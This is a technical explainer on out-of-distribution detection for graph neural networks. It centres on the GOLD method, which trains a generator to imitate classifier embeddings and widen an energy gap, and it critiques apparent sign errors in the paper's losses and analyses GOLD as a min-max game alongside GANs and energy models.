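# Training a generator against an outlier detector: how a min-max game can shape embeddings without sampling outliers directly

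## Outliers, embeddings and energy scores

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs unlike the ones a model was trained on. A classifier trained to sort photographs into cats and dogs will still answer "cat" or "dog" to a picture of an airplane, because it has no other labels. In medical diagnosis or driving, such a mistake can do harm, and it would be better to flag the input and hand it to a person. Classifiers get much better at flagging unfamiliar inputs when their training includes examples of them. Such examples are often hard to get, so some researchers train a second model, a generator, to make them.

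### Inside a classifier

The encoder of a neural classifier, which is every layer except the last, turns an input x into a list of numbers z, called the embedding. The last layer turns the embedding into one raw score per class, called a logit. In the notation of *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), the last layer computes the logits as f = Wᵀz + b, where W has a column of weights for each class and b has a constant for each class. Two inputs with the same embedding therefore get the same logits, even if the inputs look different.

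The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For three classes with logits (5, 0, 0), the probabilities are about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes semantic shifts from covariate shifts. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the training data, so none of the model's possible labels is correct. In a covariate shift, the label still applies but the input looks different, as when a model trained on photographs is given cartoons.

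The obvious way to detect an outlier is to check whether the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made this the standard baseline, but warned that softmax probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence. Softmax only compares the known classes with one another. If an airplane happens to share the features that distinguish dogs from cats, a classifier trained on dogs and cats will label it a dog with high confidence. Li and colleagues reproduced the problem in a small network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its embeddings of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distances between embeddings did barely better than chance.

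Confidence can also grow with distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks whose units output max(0, t). Such a network is piecewise linear, and scaling an input up far enough puts it in a piece that extends to infinity, where each logit changes linearly with the scale. Unless two classes have identical weights in that piece, one logit grows faster than the rest for almost every starting input, and its softmax probability tends to 1. Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

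### The energy score

The energy score replaces the top probability with a single number computed from all the logits:

e(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

For logits (5, 0, 0), the exponentials are about 148.4, 1 and 1, which sum to 150.4, so the energy is about −5.01. For (0, 0, 0), they sum to 3, and the energy is about −1.10. Lower energy means a more familiar input. The energy depends mainly on the largest logit, since with K classes it always lies between −max f − log K and −max f.

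Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, while energy keeps it. Subtracting 5 from every logit in the first example gives (0, −5, −5), which leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy from −5.01 to −0.01. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed energy as an outlier score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 to an outlier, a photograph of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11 respectively.

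Familiar inputs tend to have low energy because ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the logits could be adjusted directly, a small training step would raise the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p and lower every other logit in proportion to its own probability. Such a step always lowers the energy when the correct class holds more than half of the probability. When the classifier is confidently wrong, the step raises the energy, because it lowers the large wrong logit that mostly determines it. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that training lowers the energy of familiar data overall. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the same claim for classifiers on graphs in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*.

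That loss has no term for outliers, so training doesn't directly control their energies, and whether they come out higher is an empirical question. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. It tested a pretrained image model with ImageNet photographs as familiar data and nature photographs as outliers, and the familiar inputs had the larger maximum logit. Their remaining logits were lower than those of the outliers, which works against the energy score, though the exponential gives those logits little weight. The theorem of Hein and colleagues is a reason for caution here too. If the largest logit rises along the ray, the energy falls without limit, and a very distant input looks extremely familiar.

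### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

A detector accepts an input as familiar if its energy is below a threshold τ and flags it otherwise. Researchers usually set τ using only familiar data, so that the detector accepts 95% of it. FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts at this setting, and lower is better. Liu and colleagues use this definition, as do the graph papers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) instead counts outliers as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

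AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen familiar input. Suppose four familiar inputs have energies −9, −8, −6 and −4, and two outliers have −5 and −2. The outlier has the higher energy in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. A threshold just above −4 accepts all the familiar inputs and one of the two outliers.

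An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and a lower one means the detector tends to rate outliers as more familiar than familiar data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 to estimate how probable an image is, and it reached an AUROC of only 15.8% when the outliers were images of house numbers. Reversing the sign of the score would raise this to 84.2%, but only someone who already had the outliers would know to reverse it. The same model scored 100% on images of Gaussian noise, whose pixels are random draws from a bell curve, and reversing the sign there would lower the AUROC to 0%.

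By these measures the energy score improves on softmax, but unevenly. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six sets of outliers, Liu and colleagues found that it cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, while AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Softmax had the better AUROC on two of the six sets, a collection of textures and the house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so almost three in four outliers were still accepted as normal data.

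### Outlier exposure and the margin loss

Much larger gains come from showing the classifier outliers during training, which Hendrycks and colleagues named outlier exposure. They add a weighted term to the classification loss, computed on a separate set of outliers. For a softmax detector, this term pushes the probabilities on outliers towards uniform. Their outliers for CIFAR were images scraped from the web, excluding any that appear in CIFAR. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on test outliers that were not in the exposure set.

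Liu and colleagues turned the same idea into a loss on energies. For a familiar input with energy e_ID and an outlier with energy e_OOD, training minimises

[max(0, e_ID − t_ID)]² + [max(0, t_OOD − e_OOD)]²

averaged over both sets and added to the classification loss with a weight of 0.1. The two constants are margins. The first term penalises familiar inputs whose energy lies above t_ID, and the second penalises outliers whose energy lies below t_OOD. For CIFAR-10 the best margins were −23 and −5. At those values the familiar picture above, with energy −11.19, would incur a penalty of 11.81², or about 139, and the house number, at −7.11, a penalty of 2.11², or about 4.5. Most of the pressure in that case is on the familiar input, whose logits would have to grow a great deal.

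Once every familiar input has energy at or below t_ID and every outlier has energy at or above t_OOD, the loss and its gradient are zero, so the term stops changing the network's weights. With a single margin on the difference between the two energies, the difference settled but the energies themselves kept drifting. Training was steadier with two separate margins.

With this loss and the web pictures as outliers, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for the softmax version of outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 it was 47.6%, compared with 58.1%. Classification error hardly changed. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the smaller differences are less reliable than the large ones. Later work on generated outliers uses energy losses derived from this bounded margin loss. Wu and colleagues applied it to graphs with the signs unchanged.

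### Nodes in graphs

A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, such as scientific papers and their citations or users and the people they follow. Each node has features, and the usual task is to predict its label. In each layer of a graph neural network, as *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) describes, one trainable function gathers messages from a node's neighbours and another combines them with the node's current representation. After two layers, a node's logits depend on all nodes within two links of it. In a graph convolutional network, the common basic design, the last layer also gathers from neighbours, so two nodes with identical embeddings can have different logits, unlike two images in an ordinary classifier.

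Graph data can shift in more ways than image data. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) gives the examples of a biomarker whose relation to health outcomes differs between hospitals, and products that shoppers start buying together although the products have not changed. The outliers in the benchmarks are nodes from classes left out of training, nodes with altered links or features, papers from later years, and users from another region.

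Plain scores can fail badly on such data. *GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on networks of users of the streaming site Twitch, with one region's network as familiar data and three others as outliers. The softmax score had an AUROC of 33.6%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the plain energy score had 51.2%.

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to spread energies along the links, replacing each node's energy with a weighted average of its own value and the mean of its neighbours' values. With equal weights, a node at −2 whose neighbours average −6 moves to −4. In the comparison in *GOLD*, this step raises AUROC from 83.1% to 91.3% on the Cora citation network. The method relies on linked nodes tending to come from the same distribution, so an outlier surrounded by familiar nodes will look more familiar after averaging.

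### Where the outliers come from

Outlier exposure assumes that outliers are available for training. The web supplies millions of outlier photographs. For graphs, as Wang and colleagues argue, collecting outliers is often infeasible, and there is no general pretrained generator comparable to image models such as Stable Diffusion.

The available outliers may also be the wrong ones, because nobody knows in advance what a deployed system will meet, and a boundary fitted to one kind of outlier may be wrong for another. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the choice of training outliers matters a good deal. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Outliers made by adding noise to familiar images did not help at all with new kinds, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 web pictures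 did nearly as well as the full collection.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that outlier exposure leaves the basic mismatch in place, since the classifier is still trained to predict labels, while the user wants to know where an input came from. As part of their evidence, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of familiar images and outliers from four ImageNet models, and on the harder sets even this could not separate the two cleanly. No new score computed from the same embeddings can get around that limit. Training that changes the encoder might, and outlier exposure does change it, but only in response to the outliers used in training.

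The remaining option is to generate outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an earlier method that trains an image generator alongside the classifier, and it raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training on real, varied images raised the same network's AUROC to 97.2%. The detector takes embeddings as input, so a generator can produce those instead of whole images or graphs. An embedding is a short list of numbers, 64 in the graph networks that Wang and colleagues use. Some methods choose artificial embeddings by a fixed rule, for instance from the sparse edges of a class. GOLD trains a generator to imitate the embeddings of familiar nodes and uses its output as the outliers, without any outside data.

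## The two-step scheme: imitate the embeddings, then widen the energy gap

GOLD has three trainable parts: a graph classifier, a generator that turns random noise into embeddings, and a small detector network that converts a node's energy score into a more discriminating one. Training alternates between two steps. In the generator step, the classifier's weights stay frozen while the generator learns to imitate its embeddings of familiar nodes. In the detector step, the generated embeddings stay fixed while the classifier and detector learn to give them higher energy than the real ones. No loss acts directly on the distance between real and generated embeddings. Any separation comes from the energy losses' effect on the encoder, which is why Wang and colleagues call the scheme implicitly adversarial.

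### One round of training

The classifier is a two-layer graph convolutional network. The first layer produces the embeddings that GOLD imitates, and the second turns them into logits. Both layers aggregate information from each node's neighbours.

All three networks start with random weights. Each round of the algorithm then runs in this order:

1. Run the encoder on the familiar graph and collect the embeddings of its nodes.
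2. For M₁ epochs, train the generator on those embeddings.
3. Draw noise vectors from a normal distribution.
4. Turn the noise into pseudo-outliers with the generator, and keep them.
5. For M₂ epochs, first update the classifier on the class labels, then update the classifier and the detector together on the energy losses, which compare familiar embeddings with the stored pseudo-outliers.
6. Go back to the start with the changed encoder.

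The generator gets far more epochs than the classifier. Depending on the dataset, Wang and colleagues chose the generator's epochs, M₁, from 100, 200, 600 and 800, and the classifier's, M₂, from the range 5 to 20. They stopped training early to limit the drop in accuracy on familiar nodes. The number of rounds can be small. In the Twitch run they plot, the generator trains at epochs 1 and 15, and the energies have settled by epoch 22.

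The encoder starts out untrained, so the generator first imitates embeddings that don't yet reflect any labels. Its target improves in later rounds as the encoder is trained. The pseudo-outliers from the previous round resemble the encoder's old embeddings, and retraining the generator makes them resemble the current ones.

The pseudocode uses one symbol for the familiar embeddings in both steps, but the encoder must recompute them at every epoch. If the detector step reused the embeddings collected at the start of the round, its losses could change only the last layer and the detector, whereas Wang and colleagues rely on gradients that reach the encoder. The pseudo-outliers enter at the last layer as plain numbers, so the losses on them can adjust that layer and the detector but can't change the encoder directly.

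Reusing one batch of pseudo-outliers for a whole detector step saves time, because a diffusion model needs hundreds of network passes to make a sample. It also means that by the last epoch the classifier is separating its current embeddings from imitations of embeddings it produced up to 20 epochs earlier.

### Imitating the embeddings

The main generator is a latent diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to undo the gradual addition of noise, and a latent one adds that noise to embeddings instead of raw data.

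Take a familiar embedding z₀ and a number of noise steps T. After s steps the noisy version is

z_s = √ᾱ_s · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε

where ε is a vector of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor ᾱ_s comes from a fixed schedule: each step has a noise level β, and ᾱ_s is the product of (1 − β) over the first s steps. In GOLD, β rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02, and T is 600, 800 or 1,000. With T = 600, the halfway point is about 0.47 · z₀ + 0.88 · ε, so the embedding is still visible under the noise. At the last step its weight has dropped to about 0.05.

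A small network receives z_s and s and outputs a guess ε̂ at the noise. Training minimises

L_Gen = E ‖ε − ε̂(z_s, s)‖²

averaged over embeddings, steps and noise draws. A good guess at the noise is also a good guess at the clean embedding, since the first equation can be solved for z₀ once ε is known. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards from step T, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. The network has two or three layers of 128 to 512 units, depending on the dataset.

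The generator isn't given class labels, so it learns the distribution of all familiar embeddings pooled together, and nothing steers it towards the edge of a class or the gap between two classes. It also has little data by the standards of image models. Each node supplies one embedding, and the familiar graphs range from 904 nodes, in a version of Cora with some classes left out, to 53,160, in a citation network of arXiv papers.

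The lighter alternative is a variational autoencoder. One network compresses an embedding z into a distribution over short codes u, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs z from a code drawn from that distribution. The objective is

E[log p(z | u)] − KL(q(u | z) ‖ p(u))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the codes' distribution q is from a standard normal distribution p, and keeps the codes in a region that can be sampled later. Generating a pseudo-outlier then takes one draw from the normal distribution and one pass through the decoder, while the diffusion model needs 600 or more passes.

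Wang and colleagues' formula minimises this expression together with the diffusion loss. That would train the decoder to reconstruct badly, because the expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data and should be maximised. Their text describes minimising a reconstruction loss, which is the same expression with its sign reversed, so the formula is almost certainly a slip. A similar problem in the energy losses is harder to explain as a slip.

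### Giving the imitations an energy

To compare real and generated embeddings, GOLD needs an energy for each. It computes one from the logits and then averages the energies along the graph's links, as in GNNSafe, the method of Wu and colleagues, whose published code it builds on. With e⁽ᵏ⁾ for the list of all node energies after k rounds, the rule is

e⁽ᵏ⁾ = α · e⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − α) · D⁻¹A · e⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾

A is the table of links, with a 1 wherever two nodes connect, and D holds each node's number of links, so D⁻¹A · e is the average energy of each node's neighbours. Both GNNSafe and GOLD set α to 0.5 and run two rounds.

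Suppose three nodes form a chain A–B–C with energies −8, −8 and −2. After one round the energies are −8, −6.5 and −5, and after two they are −7.25, −6.5 and −5.75. C has moved most of the way towards the others. A has moved too, although its only neighbour started with the same energy, because C's influence reaches it through B in the second round. The difference between the ends of the chain has shrunk from 6 to 1.5.

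When Wu and colleagues tried between 1 and 64 rounds, AUROC rose at first and then fell, which they attribute to energies becoming too alike. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* points out that extreme values cause a different problem, because nothing limits how low an energy can go. If B's energy in the example were −80, one round would take C from −2 to −41, and C would look like a very ordinary node despite being an obvious outlier.

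GNNSafe's averaging needs no training and can be applied to an already trained classifier. GOLD also uses the averaged energies in its training losses. A loss on one node therefore also trains the logits of nodes up to two links away. Since the classifier has two layers, features up to four links away can affect that loss.

The generator produces pseudo-outliers without any links, but both the last layer and the averaging use links, and Wang and colleagues do not specify how they supply them. They could treat each generated embedding as an isolated node. The last layer would then just multiply the embedding by its weights, as in an image classifier, and with no neighbours to average over, the generated energies would not be smoothed as the familiar ones are. Or they could put the generated embeddings in place of the familiar nodes and reuse the familiar graph's links. But linked nodes in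 a real graph tend to resemble each other, while independent draws from a generator would not be expected to, and averaging over unrelated neighbours pulls energies towards the middle more strongly than averaging over similar ones. Under either arrangement, real and generated energies could differ even if every embedding were a perfect imitation.

### The detector and its losses

The detector step keeps the ordinary classification loss, written as the log-probability of the correct class, which training maximises. It adds a regulariser on the classifier's energy e. This regulariser is intended to be the bounded margin loss of Liu and colleagues, with pseudo-outliers in place of real ones and the same margins t_ID and t_OOD. For Twitch, Wang and colleagues tried −5, −4 and −3 for t_ID and 1, 2 and 3 for t_OOD. The Twitch classifier has two classes, so an energy of −4 requires a largest logit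 of roughly 4, while an energy of 2 requires both logits to be near −2.7.

The remaining losses involve the detector, a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain network of fully connected layers. Its only input is the energy e, a single number. Wang and colleagues added it because the energy becomes less distinct when there are many classes, or when the classifier confuses some of them. It has two outputs, m₀(e) for "familiar" and m₁(e) for "outlier", and a softmax turns these into probabilities p₀ and p₁. Training maximises

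L_Unc = E_ID[log p₀(e)] + E_gen[log p₁(e)]

where E_ID averages over familiar nodes and E_gen over pseudo-outliers. This is ordinary two-class classification, and GOLD borrows the loss from VOS, one of the earlier image methods that choose artificial embeddings by a fixed rule.

With only the energy as input, the detector can't distinguish two embeddings that have the same energy, even if they point in different directions. But it can learn a nonlinear function of the energy. If familiar nodes had energies around −5 and outliers had energies around −1 and −12, no single threshold would separate them, but a network with hidden layers could learn to accept the middle range and reject energies on either side.

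GOLD does not use p₀ as its final score. It applies the energy formula a second time, to the detector's outputs:

e′ = −log(exp m₀(e) + exp m₁(e))

Outputs of (6, 0) mean a familiar node with 99.8% confidence, and outputs of (0, 6) mean an outlier with the same confidence. Both give e′ ≈ −6.0, because e′ depends mostly on the larger output, while the two-class loss depends only on the difference between the outputs. A detector could therefore classify every node correctly and still have an e′ that doesn't distinguish familiar nodes from outliers.

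A further loss, the divergence regulariser, is there to set the level of the outputs:

L_DReg = E_ID[max(0, e − e′)²] + E_gen[max(0, e′ − e)²]

Training also maximises a term that rewards a transformed energy e′ below the original energy e for familiar nodes, and above it for pseudo-outliers. A familiar node with e = −5 and detector outputs (6, 0) has an e′ about 1 lower than e, so it contributes about 1. A pseudo-outlier with e = −1.3 and outputs (−3, 1) has e′ ≈ −1.0 and contributes about 0.09. The detector classifies both nodes correctly, as the two-class loss requires, and both energies have moved in the rewarded direction, widening the gap between them from 3.7 to 5.

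The energy losses combine into one weighted sum:

L_Div = μ · L_EReg + λ · L_Unc + γ · L_DReg

Wang and colleagues tuned each weight between 0 and 1.5 for each dataset, so tuning could remove a loss by setting its weight to 0. They write the method as a single objective, L_Gen + L_CLS + L_Div, which the generator minimises and the classifier and detector maximise, although the generator's loss is L_Gen alone.

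### Which way the energy regulariser pushes

The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the energy regulariser does not match its purpose. They maximise

L_EReg = [max(0, t_ID − e_ID)]² + [max(0, e_OOD − t_OOD)]²

averaged over familiar nodes and outliers. The bounded loss, by contrast, minimises [max(0, e_ID − t_ID)]² + [max(0, t_OOD − e_OOD)]². Compared with that loss, both the subtractions and the direction of training are reversed. The two reversals look as if they should cancel, but because of the cut-off at zero they do not. The table shows the push on a node's energy, measured by the slope of the loss, when t_ID is −4 and t_OOD is 2.

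| Node | Energy | Printed formula, maximised | Bounded loss, minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | −2 | none | down, 4 |
| Familiar | −6 | down, 4 | none |
| Familiar | −10 | down, 12 | none |
| Pseudo-outlier | 0 | none | up, 4 |
| Pseudo-outlier | 5 | up, 6 | none |

The printed formula pushes only the nodes that are already on the correct side of their margin, whereas the bounded loss pushes only those on the wrong side. The push grows without limit as nodes move further past the margin, which encourages the extreme energies that do the most damage when averaged over neighbours.

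The printed formula might have no effect at the start of training. An untrained network usually has logits near zero, which gives an energy of about −0.7 in a two-class problem. With margins of −4 and 2, the energies of all familiar nodes and pseudo-outliers would lie between the margins, where the slope is zero. The regulariser would act only after the other losses had moved some nodes' energies past a margin, whereas the bounded loss would act on every node from the first epoch.

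Changing only "maximise" to "minimise" would not fix the formula. It would then push familiar nodes with energies below −4 up to −4 and outliers with energies above 2 down to 2, moving the two groups closer together.

One possible origin is a change of sign convention. Some detectors score inputs by the negative energy, log Σₖ exp(fₖ), which is high for familiar inputs. If e in the printed formula stood for this score, minimising the formula would push familiar scores up to t_ID and outlier scores down to t_OOD, as intended. Two versions of the paper give this some support. In both, the detector outputs 0 when e is at or above the threshold. Wang and colleagues define 0 as familiar in one version, which is right for the negative energy, and as outlier in the other, which is right for the ordinary energy. The formula for the regulariser is the same in both.

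The margins, however, make sense only for the ordinary energy. If the scores were negative energies, t_ID = −4 and t_OOD = 2 would require familiar nodes to score above −4 and outliers below 2, and a node scoring 0 would meet both conditions. With ordinary energies, the bounded loss pushes familiar nodes below −4 and outliers above 2. Wang and colleagues also describe their regulariser as energy-bounded and as following Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, and they started from the GNNSafe code.

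The experiments most likely used the bounded loss, but the evidence for this is indirect. Only the code in Wang and colleagues' public GitHub repository could settle which form they ran. Until someone checks it, the regulariser's sign remains unresolved, and it makes sense for anyone reimplementing GOLD from the paper to try the bounded form first.

When Wang and colleagues trained with the energy regulariser alone, AUROC was 10.4% on one of the three Cora tests, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking, but 94.7% and 92.9% on the other two. A wrong sign in the regulariser should have harmed all three results. The reversal may instead come from the detector network, which this loss alone does not train. If the final score still passed through the detector, the direction of the ranking would depend on its random starting weights.

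The energy loss in pytorch-ood, a public library of detection methods, has the standard form of Liu and colleagues in its branch for ordinary classification (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*). In the branch for image segmentation, where every pixel gets a label, the outlier term should subtract the energy from the margin. Because of a misplaced bracket, it instead subtracts the logits from the margin and takes the energy of the result, which depends mainly on the smallest logit.

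The divergence regulariser has the same shape as the printed energy regulariser, but a misprint is less likely here because the GOLD paper's appendix also uses the maximised form in a proof about e′. Maximising it pushes a familiar node's e′ down only if e′ is already below e, and then without limit. If e′ is above e, this loss doesn't help lower it, and the node depends on the two-class loss instead.

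The divergence regulariser also trains the classifier, sometimes in the wrong direction. For a familiar node it acts on, the push on the original energy e is proportional to 1 − r, where r is the change in e′ when e rises by one unit. If r is greater than 1, the detector magnifies differences in energy, and maximising the loss lowers e, as it should. If r is less than 1, maximising the loss raises e, because raising e then widens the gap between e and e′. The energy regulariser would oppose this. The weights μ and γ determine which effect is stronger, which is one reason to tune them separately on every dataset.

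### What remains after training

The generator is used only during training. To score a new node, the classifier computes its logits, which give a predicted class and an energy. Two rounds of averaging over neighbours adjust the energy, and the detector network converts the result to e′. The node is accepted or flagged by comparing e′ with a threshold. The score therefore depends on the node's links as well as its features.

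At this stage, GOLD does the same work as GNNSafe plus one pass through the small detector network. Wang and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds to score the Twitch data with the diffusion version of GOLD and 0.08 seconds with GNNSafe. The generator adds time only to training, which took 9.0 seconds with the diffusion version, 2.8 seconds with the variational autoencoder, and 2.4 seconds with GNNSafe.

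## Is it a min-max game?

GOLD's single formula sums the imitation loss L_Gen, the classification term L_CLS and the energy losses L_Div. Taken literally, it defines a min-max game like those behind generative adversarial networks (GANs). The algorithm departs from this formula, so the theory of such games applies to GOLD only in part.

### Costs, equilibria and the order of play

A min-max objective is a single function V(a, b) shared by two players. One chooses a to make V small, and the other chooses b to make it large. In machine learning, each player is a set of weights that training adjusts to lower that player's loss.

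A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' losses always add up to zero, so any change that lowers one player's loss raises the other's by the same amount. Every min-max objective V defines such a game, in which one player minimizes V and the other minimizes −V. In a general-sum game, the losses can be any two functions of the players' choices, so the players' interests may partly agree.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can lower its loss by changing only its own choice. For neural networks, Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses a local version, in which each player's weights are at a local minimum of that player's loss while the other's weights stay fixed.

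The order of play matters because the second player can respond to the first. Suppose player A picks a number a between 0 and 1 to minimize V = (a − b)², and player B picks b from the same range to maximize it. If A commits first, it should choose 0.5, because B will then choose 0 or 1 and V will be 0.25. Any other choice would let B make V larger. If B commits first, A copies the number and V is 0. So the minimum over a of the maximum over b is 0.25, while the maximum over b of the minimum over a is 0. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, since A can lower V whenever the numbers differ and B can raise it whenever they are equal.

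The two orders give the same value if V is convex (bowl-shaped) in the minimiser's choice and concave (dome-shaped) in the maximiser's, but here V is convex in both.

A game can be equivalent to a zero-sum game even when the players' costs don't add up to zero. Removing a term from a player's cost changes neither its best choice nor its gradient if the term doesn't depend on that player's choice. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) notes that a GAN with a separate cost for each network can be strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. So a fair test of a training scheme is whether each player follows the gradient of every part of V that depends on its own weights.

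### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed training two networks together. The generator G turns random noise into samples. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Their value function is

V(D, G) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

where E_p averages over the training data, whose density is p, and E_q averages over the generator's samples, whose density is q. The discriminator maximises V and the generator minimises it.

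The best discriminator for a fixed generator follows from looking at one point x at a time. That point contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to V, a dome-shaped function of D whose slope is p/D − q/(1 − D). The slope is zero at

D* = p / (p + q)

The logit of D*, which is log(D*/(1 − D*)), equals log(p/q). If the training data are three times as dense as the generated samples at some point, D* is 0.75 there and the logit is log 3, about 1.10. If the densities are equal, D* is 0.5 and the logit is 0. So an ordinary two-class classifier can estimate the ratio of two densities without a formula for either.

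Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. So if the generator moves first and the discriminator responds optimally, the generator does best by matching the data distribution exactly, which makes D* equal to 0.5 everywhere.

If the discriminator commits first and scores some points higher than others, the generator can put all its samples there, so the discriminator's best choice is to output 0.5 everywhere. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) derives this constant discriminator for a broad family of GANs. The value is again −log 4, because V is linear in q and concave in D. But every generator scores the same against a constant discriminator, including one that always produces the same sample, so the order of play affects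 what the generator learns even though it doesn't change the value. The two values are equal only because both players are free to choose any function. In practice they choose network weights, and as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out, results that rely on convexity don't apply there.

The generator has no direct access to the training data. Backpropagation computes how the discriminator's output would change if a generated sample moved slightly, and uses this to update the generator's weights. This fails when the generator is doing badly, because the gradient becomes small. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's logit is −D, so if the discriminator gives a sample a 1% chance of being real, the slope has size 0.01.

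The usual remedy is a "non-saturating" loss, in which the generator minimises −log D(x) on its own samples. The slope is then −(1 − D), or −0.99 in the same case, which is 99 times as strong. But the two losses are no longer negatives of each other, so no single value function describes the game. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) treats the min-max GAN as the special case in which both networks share an objective. So the GAN as people commonly train it is already a general-sum game. It is still adversarial, because the generator's loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes.

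### Energy models with a learned sampler

An energy model gives every input x an energy e(x) and defines a probability density from it:

p_e(x) = exp(−e(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(−e) over all possible inputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximum-likelihood training raises the average log-density of the training data, which is −E_data[e] − log Z. The first part is easy to compute, but Z involves every possible image or embedding.

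A learned sampler gets around this. Take any distribution q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p_e is never negative, and written out it equals E_q[e] − H(q) + log Z. Here H(q) is the entropy of q, which is larger the more spread out q is. It follows that −log Z is at most E_q[e] − H(q), with equality exactly when q = p_e. Minimising over q therefore recovers −log Z, and maximum likelihood becomes

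max over e, min over q, of E_q[e] − E_data[e] − H(q)

The two players are the energy function and the sampler. For a fixed sampler, training lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples. For a fixed energy function, training moves the samples to low energy while keeping them spread out. Unlike the non-saturating GAN's objective, this is a true min-max objective, provided the entropy term is exact.

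A two-input example shows what the entropy term does. Suppose the only inputs are A, with energy 0, and B, with energy 1. Then p_e gives A a probability of about 73% and B about 27%. For q = p_e, the average energy is 0.27 and the entropy is 0.58, so E_q[e] − H(q) is −0.31. A sampler that always produces A scores 0, which is worse. Without the entropy term, p_e would score 0.27 and the sampler that always produces A would still score 0, so the best sampler would produce only A. In general, the entropy term stops the sampler from putting all its probability on the lowest-energy inputs and makes p_e its best response.

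Kim and Bengio (2016), in *Deep Directed Generative Models with Energy-Based Probability Estimation*, trained an energy network and a generator in this way. They could not compute the generator's entropy, so they approximated its effect with a regulariser that relies on batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of examples. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, instead estimated the gradient of the entropy, using 20 weighted samples for each estimate. MCMC stands for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the slower way of sampling, which changes a starting input in many small random steps until it is approximately a draw from p_e.

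Their experiments suggest that the entropy term matters, though less than the theory implies. They fitted a model with a computable likelihood to images of handwritten digits. Exact maximum likelihood reached a test log-likelihood of −791, their method −1138, and their method without the entropy term −1214. A standard method based on Markov chains reached −4207. On a dataset with 1,000 distinct combinations of digits, the sampler produced 999 of them with the entropy term and 998 without it. Without the entropy term, a perfect best response would have collapsed to a single point, but a network that takes a few gradient steps at a time never reaches that response.

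Grathwohl and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier, using log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)), the negative of the energy score, as its unnormalised log-density. Training raises both the classifier's accuracy and the likelihood of its inputs, and a generator supplies the samples. Of these schemes, it is the true min-max game most similar to GOLD, but its generator makes whole inputs and its loss contains the classifier's energy.

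The order of play explains a weakness of the energy game. The objective is linear in e. If the sampler adapts too slowly, the energy function is effectively trained against a fixed sampler, and it can raise the objective without limit by lowering the energy of real data. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, saw this on toy data, where the energy of the training points drifted towards minus infinity. In a separate test they fixed the energy at the correct answer, and the sampler still missed parts of the distribution. Their remedy trains the sampler on the objective above and the energy function on an upper bound on its own loss. The bound adds a penalty on the energy's gradient. This penalty also depends on the sampler, but the sampler isn't trained on it, so the more stable version is a general-sum game by the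 test given earlier.

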